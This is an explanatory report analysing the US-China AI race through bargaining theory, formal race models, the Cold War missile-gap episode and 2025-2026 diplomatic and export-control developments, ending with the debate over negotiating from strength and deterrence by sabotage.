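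Fearon finds two good explanations for why states sometimes miss a mutually better deal, even if one nearly always exists. The first is that states have private information about their strength and determination, and reasons to misrepresent it. The second is that they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. *War Is in the Error Term* replies that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so chance plays a part in whether any particular dispute ends in war. The theory can therefore identify what makes a deal harder to reach, but it can't predict whether two governments will reach one.

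### A race for a prize worth 100

The same reasoning applies to an AI race. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and racing carries a 20 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing. If both sides agree that the leader would win with probability 0.9 if there is no disaster, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72 to the leader and 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8 to the follower. Each side will accept a deal that gives it more than it expects from racing.

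| Beliefs about who would win | Leader needs | Follower needs | Left to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the leader 0.9 | 72 | 8 | 20 |
| Both give each side 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Leader gives itself 0.9, follower gives itself 0.4 | 72 | 32 | None (4 short) |
| Leader gives itself 0.6, follower gives itself 0.1 | 48 | 8 | 44 |

In the first two rows, a deal saves the 20 that the race would destroy on average. The room for a deal is the same in both rows, although the leader gets between 72 and 92 if it is far ahead and between 40 and 60 at parity.

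In the third row, no deal is possible. The two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1.3, so together they want 104 out of 100. If *d* is the chance of disaster, a deal exists only if the two estimates add up to less than 1 / (1 − *d*), which here is 1.25. The sides can thus be jointly overconfident by up to 25 percentage points and still have a deal available. If the chance of disaster were 5 percent, the limit would be about five points, so a shared fear of disaster makes a deal much more robust to overconfidence.

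The fourth row shows that disagreement is harmless when each side is modest about its own position. It becomes dangerous when the US government is sure it has a long lead and the Chinese government is sure it has almost caught up. Published estimates of the gap range from under two months to about a year, so both governments could find figures to support their view.

The sides can also disagree about the risk of disaster. Suppose they agree that the leader would win with probability 0.9, but the leader puts the chance of disaster at only 5 percent. The leader then needs 85.5, and the amount left to share falls from 20 to 6.5. If instead only the follower puts the chance at 5 percent, the follower needs 9.5 and 18.5 is left. The leader's estimate of the risk matters far more because the leader is far more likely to win.

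### Where the comparison with war is imperfect

The analogy is weakest in assuming that the prize can be divided. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, argue that a race for a powerful new technology may shift power so suddenly that it makes little sense to think of the outcome as a divided prize. Two governments could still agree to share the benefits, perhaps through joint ownership of the most advanced systems. But if one of them gained control of a decisive technology, it could ignore the agreement. Powell (2006) argues more generally that disputes over seemingly indivisible prizes are really commitment problems.

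Peace continues if nobody does anything, whereas the AI race is already under way and will continue unless the sides act to stop it. A careful developer can also lower the risk, which the example fixes at 20 percent. Fearon treats each state as a single decision-maker, but private companies with their own interests do most of the racing in AI. Nobody knows how to convert a six-month lead into a probability of winning. The example helps show the direction of each factor's effect, but its numbers are arbitrary.

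### Why the sides may keep disagreeing

Two rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate of their chances. Fearon concludes that if rational governments disagree, each must know something that the other doesn't. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, but a government has a reason to exaggerate its strength if it wants better terms, and to hide it if it is planning a surprise. Neither government can therefore put much trust in the other's statements alone.

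Fearon's main example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It couldn't use this knowledge to win concessions, because Russia had no reason to believe mere claims and revealing Japan's plans would have made them less likely to work.

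AI developers have a similar problem. A company's claim to have a much stronger model in reserve is hard to believe until outsiders can test the model, but giving them access lets rivals copy the model's outputs. Open-weight releases are more convincing because anyone can run and test the model, but they show only the least that a developer can do.

Fearon suspects that the difficulty of judging relative power may cause more disagreement than private information does. If private information were the main cause, leaders should lower their estimate of their own chances when an opponent stands firm, but Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis. The AI gap seems to present the same difficulty, because analysts who use the same public scores still produce estimates that differ by months. If so, agreeing on how to measure the gap could remove some of the disagreement without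 either government revealing a secret.

### When the gap is expected to change

The analysis so far has assumed a constant lead. Suppose instead that the leader's chance of winning is 0.9 today and that both sides expect it to fall to 0.6 next year. Racing now is worth 72 to the leader and 8 to the follower, so both would prefer a deal that gave the leader 75 and the follower 25. But next year the follower could get 32 by racing, so it would then demand at least that much, leaving the leader with at most 68. The leader therefore does better by racing now. The follower would be willing to promise to accept 25 next year too, but nothing would force it to keep that promise.

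A growing lead causes the same problem in reverse. If the leader's chance is 0.6 today and both sides expect it to be 0.9 next year, the follower can get 32 by racing now. Next year the leader would insist on at least 72, leaving the follower with at most 28. The follower will refuse to slow down because it expects to be permanently behind once it does.

In both cases the sides agree completely about the gap and its future. The deal fails if the leader's chances are expected to change by more than 25 percentage points, which is also the limit for joint overconfidence. The example ignores anything the sides gain in the meantime. Fearon's full model lets the rising side make concessions while it is still weak, but conflict still follows if the shift in power is large enough compared with the losses from fighting.

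Fearon concludes from this that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear an attack. German leaders had this worry about Russia's growing army before 1914. Fearon thinks it made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

A steady gap should thus be easier to bargain over than a changing one, whatever its size. The measured gap has been fairly steady, but governments act on what they expect, and American chip purchases give Beijing a reason to expect to fall further behind.

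One remedy is for the rising side to give up some of the sources of its new strength. In the AI race, it could accept a limit on its computing power. Concessions to the weaker side are riskier if they make it stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Advanced chips would also strengthen the side that receives them. But Fearon notes that this problem leads to war only if the smallest possible transfer changes the odds abruptly, and a government can release chips in small batches and stop if the other side breaks its word. It can't do that with a model's weights, because the other side keeps them for good once it has them.

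### Lead time as a safety margin

A lead also gives the leader time to be cautious. If the follower needs six months to reach the leader's present level, the leader can pause development for up to six months to test its models and fix their faults without falling behind. Each month of pause shortens the lead by a month, provided the follower keeps going.

The forward-looking gap measures this margin, but most published estimates are of the backward-looking gap, which can be very different. A follower that is short of chips may need longer than the leader did to make the same progress, while one that copies the leader's outputs may need less time. If the follower stole the weights of the leader's best model, the margin would disappear immediately.

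Under an agreement to pause, the lead also has to cover the time it takes to catch a cheat. Suppose both sides stop, but the follower secretly carries on at its normal pace. If the leader needs four months to discover this and another month to restart, the follower gains five months. A leader that was six months ahead is still one month ahead, while a leader that was three months ahead is now two months behind. The condition for staying in front is

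lead − time already spent on caution > time to detect cheating + time to restart.

The leader in the first case would therefore have had room for less than one month of extra testing before the pause. The condition is a little too strict if secrecy slows down a follower that cheats. At half speed, the follower would gain only two and a half months.

The follower has no lead to protect it if the other side cheats. If the leader cheats for five months, a six-month gap grows to 11 months. Fast detection therefore matters at least as much to the follower as to the leader, though the leader's fear of cheating usually gets the attention.

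*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simple model of the temptation to cheat. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, disaster is worth 0, and winning the race is worth some multiple of keeping the agreement. The key quantity is the chance that the first side to break the agreement wins the race. That chance may be close to 50 percent if the other side notices quickly, and much higher if the cheater can build a substantial lead first.

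An equal split of the prize of 100 fits this model if each half is worth 1 and winning the whole prize is worth 2. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 percent and the loser gets nothing. When detection is fast, a cheat has a 50 percent chance of winning, so cheating is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.8. That is less than the 1 each side gets from the agreement, so both keep it. If slow detection raises the cheat's chance of winning to 70 percent, cheating is worth 1.12 and the agreement collapses. The two options are equal when the cheat's chance of winning is 62.5 percent. Repeated dealings often help rivals trust each other, but as Fearon points out, they don't help if being cheated once can eliminate a player for good.

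### How much risk rivals choose to take

The calculations above treat the danger of racing as fixed, but in other models the rivals choose it. The simplest is in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), which defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows a country's progress, so a country that pauses alone loses security, and both end up with as little safety as possible. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but it follows fairly directly from the assumption that governments care about relative capability and hardly at all about disaster.

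*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives disaster more weight. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Their choice depends on the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology and how uncertain the technology is. The model is meant to find how harmful a loss of control must be before pausing is in a state's own interest. If disaster in the worked example means losing 100 rather than winning nothing, racing is worth only 52 to a leader with a 0.9 chance of winning and −12 to the follower, which would then prefer even a deal that gave it nothing.

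*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice of risk in more detail. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. With a safety level of 0.7, the winner has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. The teams all have the same level of enmity, which is how much they mind losing to a rival. At an enmity of 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

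If everyone's capability is public, the leader's choice is simple:

leader's safety = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. This uses up its whole lead, because a rival with a safety level of zero would then have the same score. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety level to 0.6, so a milder rivalry has the same effect as a longer lead.

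The surprising result concerns information. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about its position has little reason to cut corners on safety. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. If every team's capability is public, any two teams with similar capabilities cut corners, even when both are strong. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information. When enmity between teams is low, however, the risk can be higher when teams know only their own capability than when everyone's is public.

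The model leaves out a lot. The highest score always wins, so luck doesn't affect the outcome. The teams choose once and can't learn, catch up or negotiate.

### Luck, secrecy and historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to this model. In their version, a state with a better score is only more likely to win, and a number called decisiveness (*m*) determines how much more:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × lead in score)).

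A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 73 percent if it is 5, and 98 percent if it is 20. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners is more tempting when a small lead decides the race.

Luck also changes the result about information, making public knowledge of capabilities more dangerous than secrecy only in very decisive races. For one set of parameter values with high enmity, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous option at an *m* of about 6, where a lead of 0.2 gives a 77 percent chance of winning. Below that, public knowledge is safer because a state that can see it is far behind stops taking risks.

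Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four historical cases.

| Gap behind a capable leader | Capabilities secret | Capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | High risk: the space race |
| Large | High risk: the race for intercontinental missiles | Low risk: most states under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The missile race is the most useful case for anyone measuring a gap, because the large gap in the table existed only in American estimates. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

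Four hand-picked cases can't test the theory, and some fit it loosely. South Africa, for example, wasn't really racing either superpower. The model also takes secrecy as given, although governments can spy on each other or reveal what they have. It treats decisiveness as fixed and known to everyone, whereas in AI it is one of the main points of dispute. A few months' lead could be close to decisive if AI soon speeds up its own development, but would be worth much less if followers can keep copying each advance.

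In Fearon's theory, shared information helps the sides find a deal, but the states in these race models can't make deals, so information only affects how hard they compete. Publishing a reliable estimate that the gap is small could therefore be useful during negotiations but dangerous if the two countries aren't negotiating.

### When a follower becomes reckless

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that whether a close race is the most dangerous kind depends on the follower. In their model, two states gradually learn about a technology, and at each step a state can wait or deploy what it has. More powerful versions offer a better chance of winning but carry a greater risk of disaster, which is always worse than losing. A state that has fully mastered the technology can use it safely.

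If enmity is moderate, or the follower is too weak to have much hope of winning, the follower waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it gambles by deploying a version it doesn't fully understand early, since that is its only chance of winning. The leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. In this case the danger falls when the follower catches up, because it can then compete without gambling. Between bitter rivals, a medium-sized gap can therefore be more dangerous than a tie or a very large gap.

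Improving safety can also backfire. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent, and neither does if the chance is above about 20 percent. Research that cut this chance from 21 to 16 percent would make the race as a whole more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues find that reducing enmity, by contrast, never raises the risk of disaster.

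Each state in this model can see exactly how much the other knows, and both learn at the same fixed speed however much they spend. The results also describe the safest outcome that the model's rules allow, so a real race could go worse. Stafford and colleagues warn other countries against trying to widen or narrow the gap based on these results, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

### When a deal has to enforce itself

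In the worked example, the size of an agreed lead does not affect whether a deal exists. That holds only if something makes the sides keep the deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies agreements that last only as long as both sides want them to. Under such agreements, the size of the gap can matter a great deal.

The deal in the model resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power and promise not to build a bomb. The leader shares some of its older AI discoveries, and in return the follower gives up the race for a "transformative" AI that would bring a lasting advantage. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes.

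Simply paying the follower to stay out of the race doesn't work. Once it has been out for long enough, it can no longer threaten to return, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The follower foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing technology keeps the follower a constant distance behind, so its threat to start racing again remains credible.

The right size for the gap depends on how useful ordinary AI advances are. If they are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up anyway. If they are worth more, and the stakes of the final prize are high, a deal may be possible only when the gap is in a middle range. In one example, the follower breaks the deal when it is one discovery behind, because it has a good chance of winning, and the leader breaks it when the follower is three behind, because the leader no longer has much to fear. The deal holds only when the gap is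 two discoveries. If ordinary advances are valuable enough, no deal is possible at any gap.

Stafford and Trager also find that such deals can survive some undetected cheating. However, they measure the gap in abstract units of knowledge, and nobody can say how many months one unit represents, so their model can't show whether the present American lead is too long or too short for a bargain. It does suggest that a leader who wants a lasting deal may have to let the follower stay close enough to be a threat, which a leader would normally try to prevent.

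## How governments have responded to estimates of the gap

A mistaken estimate of a gap can change policy. The supposed "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961, when Americans overestimated the Soviet missile force, affected arms spending and diplomacy. In 2025 and 2026, officials in Washington and Beijing often mentioned who was ahead in AI when they argued about chips and industrial policy, but rarely when they announced agreements on AI.

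### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In November the Gaither Committee, a group of outside experts, advised President Eisenhower to spend an extra $44 billion over five years on missiles, shelters and other defences, which was more than a year's defence budget. In December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. They based the estimate on how many missiles Soviet factories could build, because they had very little evidence of actual production.

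The estimates also tended to suit whoever made them. In June 1961 the agencies jointly estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, put the number higher. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, thought there were only a few.

Satellite photographs settled the question. The first successful Corona spy satellite mission, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the true number was four.

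John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, but in February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there wasn't one. Kennedy still asked Congress the next month for more missile submarines and twice the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. The United States ended up with 1,000 Minutemen and 656 missiles on submarines. In 1967 McNamara said that this force was larger than the country needed, and blamed uncertainty in 1961 about what the Soviet Union would build. Congress and the armed services had their own reasons for wanting more missiles, so it is hard to say how much of the build-up the mistake caused.

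The effort to measure the missile gap damaged diplomacy. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 that was looking for missile sites, among other targets. Two weeks later, a Paris summit that was supposed to discuss a nuclear test ban collapsed over the incident. In October 1961 the Kennedy administration announced that American forces were much stronger than Soviet ones. Many historians count this exposure of Soviet weakness among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year. But spy satellites later made agreements easier. When the two countries froze their numbers of missile launchers in 1972, each could count the other's from space.

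Nobody has an equivalent for AI. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but not the abilities of the models inside it.

### From R1 to the CAISI report

A week after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. Officials in Washington mostly agreed that the gap was small but disagreed about how to respond. In April the House Select Committee on China treated DeepSeek's success as a reason to tighten chip controls. David Sacks, who in June estimated the gap at three to six months, thought the United States should sell more chips abroad so that other countries wouldn't turn to Huawei.

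The US government reversed its restriction on Nvidia's H20 chips in July and agreed in December to let China buy the better H200. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the July decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, so it is hard to treat these changes as responses to estimates of the gap.

President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China must "recognise the gaps and redouble our efforts" in AI, using the country's lag to argue for self-reliance. In July, Premier Li Qiang appealed to other countries on grounds of fairness, proposing a World AI Cooperation Organization and warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

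By spring 2026 the usual view in Washington was that China was well behind, but still close enough to be a concern. Chan told the House committee on 16 April that Chinese models were "several months or more" behind (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). Chan said that export controls had slowed China in the short run but had pushed it to build its own chip industry faster.

CAISI published its eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, and Trump arrived in Beijing on 13 May. There is no public evidence that the estimate influenced the visit. China's aims seem to have been broader. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interprets Xi's approach as an attempt to prolong the trade truce, gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. A government that expects to catch up in AI would want this, but so would one with a weak economy, and CSIS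 also mentions China's economic weakness.

### The reaction to Kimi K3

The estimates had their most visible political effect in July. After Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead*, which began, "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." Axios wrote that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six- to 12-month lead, and cited CAISI's estimate of eight months. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks.

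Both accounts exaggerated the change. Axios compared CAISI's estimate for an older model with Arena's user votes, the measure on which Chinese models do best. On the ECI, the US lead at Kimi K3's launch was only slightly shorter than its average for the year.

Washington's first response was to threaten Chinese companies:

- On 20 July, Axios reported that parts of the administration were reviving an attempt to impose a de facto ban on foreign open-source models, according to Zhang (2026), in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*. They had tried before Kimi K3 existed.
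- On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions if it found that foreign models were "stealing from US companies", as Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) relates.
- By 23 July, a White House official had accused Moonshot AI of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*.
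- Trump also threatened to block American access to Chinese models. Beijing called the threats "technological bullying", DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports.

The official complaint was theft, which would have justified the threats however far behind Kimi K3 was. But the model's success most likely explains why officials returned to the subject so forcefully, since the White House had made the distillation accusation in April without a comparable response. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026) also points to a commercial motive, since many companies preferred Chinese models because they were cheaper, even though American ones were more powerful.

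Chow lists three questions that Washington was debating that week: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the US, and how to get other countries to use American AI. The list does not include whether to negotiate with Beijing.

The alarm was based on a ranking that soon changed. By mid-September, Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index because American companies had released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The drop shows how quickly a claim that the lead has gone can become outdated, while sanctions or a ban could last for years. It is not evidence about the backward-looking gap.

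### The November chip rule

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced American chips in other countries. On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security filed a rule to restrict this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The rule also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

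The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), calls the United States the global leader but doesn't mention the size of the lead or any Chinese model. It presents the rule as a way to close a loophole. Associated Press reporter Didi Tang writes in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) that Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill with the same aim in 2025. That was before the release of Kimi K3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October, so the rule wasn't necessarily a response to either model.

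A scandal is a more immediate explanation for the rule. Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also provided Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The rule's timing fits the scandal better than it fits any new estimate, though the gap may still have played a part, since chip controls are generally meant to preserve an American lead.

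The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed its drafting, and Treasury Secretary Bessent had also worked on an AI incident channel with China. The administration clearly saw tighter controls and talks as compatible.

### What the two governments have agreed

The US and China began official talks on AI under President Biden. In November 2023 he and Xi agreed to hold them, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024 without issuing a joint statement. In November 2024 the two leaders agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The gap on the ECI was about eight months when the leaders agreed to the talks, and near its 14-month peak when officials met in Geneva.

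Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a shared aim of a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with making the two governments' dialogue on AI more practical. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

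The governments made more definite commitments at the September summit in Washington, where they agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The American text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese text refers to AI. Neither text defines an incident or specifies what the governments have to tell each other, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out at once.

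*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What Will the November China-US AI Dialogue Discuss?"), a commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), raised similar concerns. The account is linked to China's state broadcaster. It proposed that the two sides use the next session, due in November, to agree on what makes a risk serious, decide which incidents to report and how quickly, and bring more countries into the discussion. It also called for consequences for a government that failed to report.

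It isn't clear whether that session took place as a separate meeting. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for that month. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had said beforehand that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

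The two governments described the Shenzhen meeting differently. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's announcement that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but doesn't mention a military agreement. Xi may have accepted the principle without wanting to publicise it, or Bessent may have presented a general remark as a firmer commitment than it was.

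The public statements fall into two groups.

| Date | Statement | Mentions who is ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Xi tells the Politburo to recognise China's gaps | Yes |
| June 2025 | Sacks puts China three to six months behind | Yes, in months |
| September 2026 | Trump is reluctant to add new guardrails because he wants to preserve US leadership | Yes |
| September 2026 | Both governments' texts on the AI dialogue and incident channel | No |
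| 16 November 2026 | Commerce Department announces its chip rule | Yes, but not the size of the lead |
| 19 November 2026 | Xi calls for cooperation on AI safety and human control | No |
| 20 November 2026 | Bessent calls the US lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models | Yes |
| 20 November 2026 | Bessent describes the agreement on military AI | Only to say that it has nothing to do with competition |

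Officials mention the lead when they discuss competition or domestic policy, but not in agreements between the two governments. This makes sense, because nothing the governments have agreed to so far would slow either one down. A channel for communicating about incidents, for example, is about as useful to the leader as to the follower. The agreements therefore can't show whether a large or a small gap would make it easier to reach a deal that does slow them down, such as a limit on training compute.

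### China's proposals and Britain's call

China's own proposals are mostly about who takes part and on what terms. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for every country to have an equal right to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies. The organisation that Li proposed in 2025 would give Beijing a forum for these ideas. China also published domestic safety frameworks in 2024 and 2025 that deal with AI escaping human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026).

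Chinese officials seem worried about AI. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks, including threats to the political regime, and named American models as examples of tools that could help hackers. But the next day Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Beijing had rejected US calls to slow down. Trump was resisting new guardrails that same month, so neither government was offering to slow down.

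On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out a plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Neither the US nor China appears to have responded formally in public by early December.

Earlier statements suggest that both could accept the principle but would disagree over the forum. Xi endorsed human control 11 days before Burnham spoke, and Bessent wants human judgment "firmly in command". But on 4 November China's foreign ministry had said that new international rules on AI and cybersecurity should come from the United Nations, and had accused Britain of smearing China over hacking (Global Times, *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims*, 2026). In 2025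 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". None of these statements cites the gap.

### The case for securing a lead first

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of negotiating from strength. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in AI, partly by keeping chips from its rivals, and then offer to share the benefits with countries that accept its terms. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he argued that even a temporary lead could become lasting, because AI can help build better AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued more explicitly for bargaining in *Situational Awareness* (2024), writing that the United States should offer China a deal once China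 can see that it is going to lose.

The strongest version of the argument is that a government will reject any deal that leaves it second if it believes it can win. A secure lead for its rival would remove that belief and let the rival offer something valuable in return.

The record since 2022 doesn't show that chip controls can secure such a lead. After four years of controls, the gap on the ECI is still about six months. Supporters can fairly reply that China still got access to chips through smuggling, licensed sales and rentals, and that it might have caught up without the controls. Nobody can test whether it would have. Large American chip purchases in 2025 and 2026 could still widen the gap.

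Two nuclear precedents are discouraging, because in neither did a commanding lead bring the follower to accept the leader's terms. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put the technology under international control, but would have given up its own bombs only after inspections were in place. The Soviet Union refused and tested a bomb three years later. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers came only after the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in land-based missiles. Two cases prove little, though, and by 1972 satellites had also made inspection much easier.

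### The case for bargaining now

Alvin Graylin, a technology executive, and Paul Triolo, a China analyst, argued in *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* (2025) that the two countries should cooperate instead of racing. In September 2026, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the gap between the countries' models "narrow and fragile", a view that underlies this position.

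A lead of a few months is shorter than most serious negotiations. The talks that led to the 1972 missile agreement took two and a half years. If the United States waits to negotiate until it feels secure, it may lose its advantage before talks have properly started, and would then have less to offer. Both countries also face dangers from models that anyone can download.

The shorter American lead and the new dialogue between the two governments may simply have coincided. The governments agreed on the dialogue in September 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared in July, but Trump had already invited Xi to Washington in May, and the immediate American response to the model was to threaten sanctions. Reuters reported plans for September talks on AI only five days after the model's launch, which leaves very little time for it to have prompted them.

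The argument for early talks depends on which way the gap is heading as well as on its size. Washington should bargain early if its lead is going to shrink, but if American chip purchases are going to widen that lead, Beijing is the one with a reason to hurry.

Chan proposes more modestly that the two countries develop common safety protocols and share information about suspicious use, because criminals and hostile groups can combine American and Chinese models to get around each company's safeguards. That reason applies whatever the size of the gap. The governments have begun to discuss something close to this proposal.

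### The case against bargaining while ahead

Trump's reluctance to add guardrails is the clearest official expression of this position. The reasoning is that a limit would hurt the leader more than the follower, because American companies would have to hold back models that already exist while Chinese companies could keep copying published methods until they reached the same limit. Outsiders also can't reliably check what a company is training, so a company that cheated could gain months. If caution is necessary, the leader can use its lead to take precautions without an agreement.

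The administration hasn't followed this reasoning strictly. China gave nothing in return for the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The administration then agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel while American models were still ahead. Bessent's distinction between competing on capability and talking about dangers that don't affect the competition probably describes the policy best.

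A leader that refuses to negotiate and then loses its advantage has to accept worse terms later. The argument against negotiating is therefore much more persuasive to someone who expects the United States to win decisively and soon.

### The Chinese objection to a freeze

China's foreign ministry said in September 2026 that American warnings about rapid AI development would only disrupt global governance. According to BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*, the research firm Omdia thinks Beijing sees such calls as an attempt to secure an American advantage.

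The objection is reasonable. If both countries stopped today, a six-month lag would become permanent, and China would also remain short of chips as long as export controls continued. China has taken the same view of nuclear weapons. In 2020 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would gladly join arms talks if the United States first reduced its arsenal to the size of China's.

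Freezing AI capabilities at present levels would keep the United States ahead, while a common ceiling at or above the level of the best American models would let China catch up and then hold both countries there. Washington would dislike the ceiling as much as Beijing dislikes a freeze. A compromise might combine a ceiling with access to chips for ordinary uses, but neither government has publicly proposed such a compromise.

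No signed agreement freezes anything, so the objection doesn't explain any failure in the talks so far. It would matter only if the governments moved from reporting incidents to limiting development.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that rival states could restrain each other without a treaty. If one state seemed close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, they could sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Knowing this, no state would try to build such AI. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

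Deterrence by sabotage is attractive because a follower doesn't need to catch up with the leader or trust it. A country that is a year behind can still damage a data centre. In principle, this would make the size of the gap much less important and give both sides a reason to negotiate limits that are safer than relying on sabotage.

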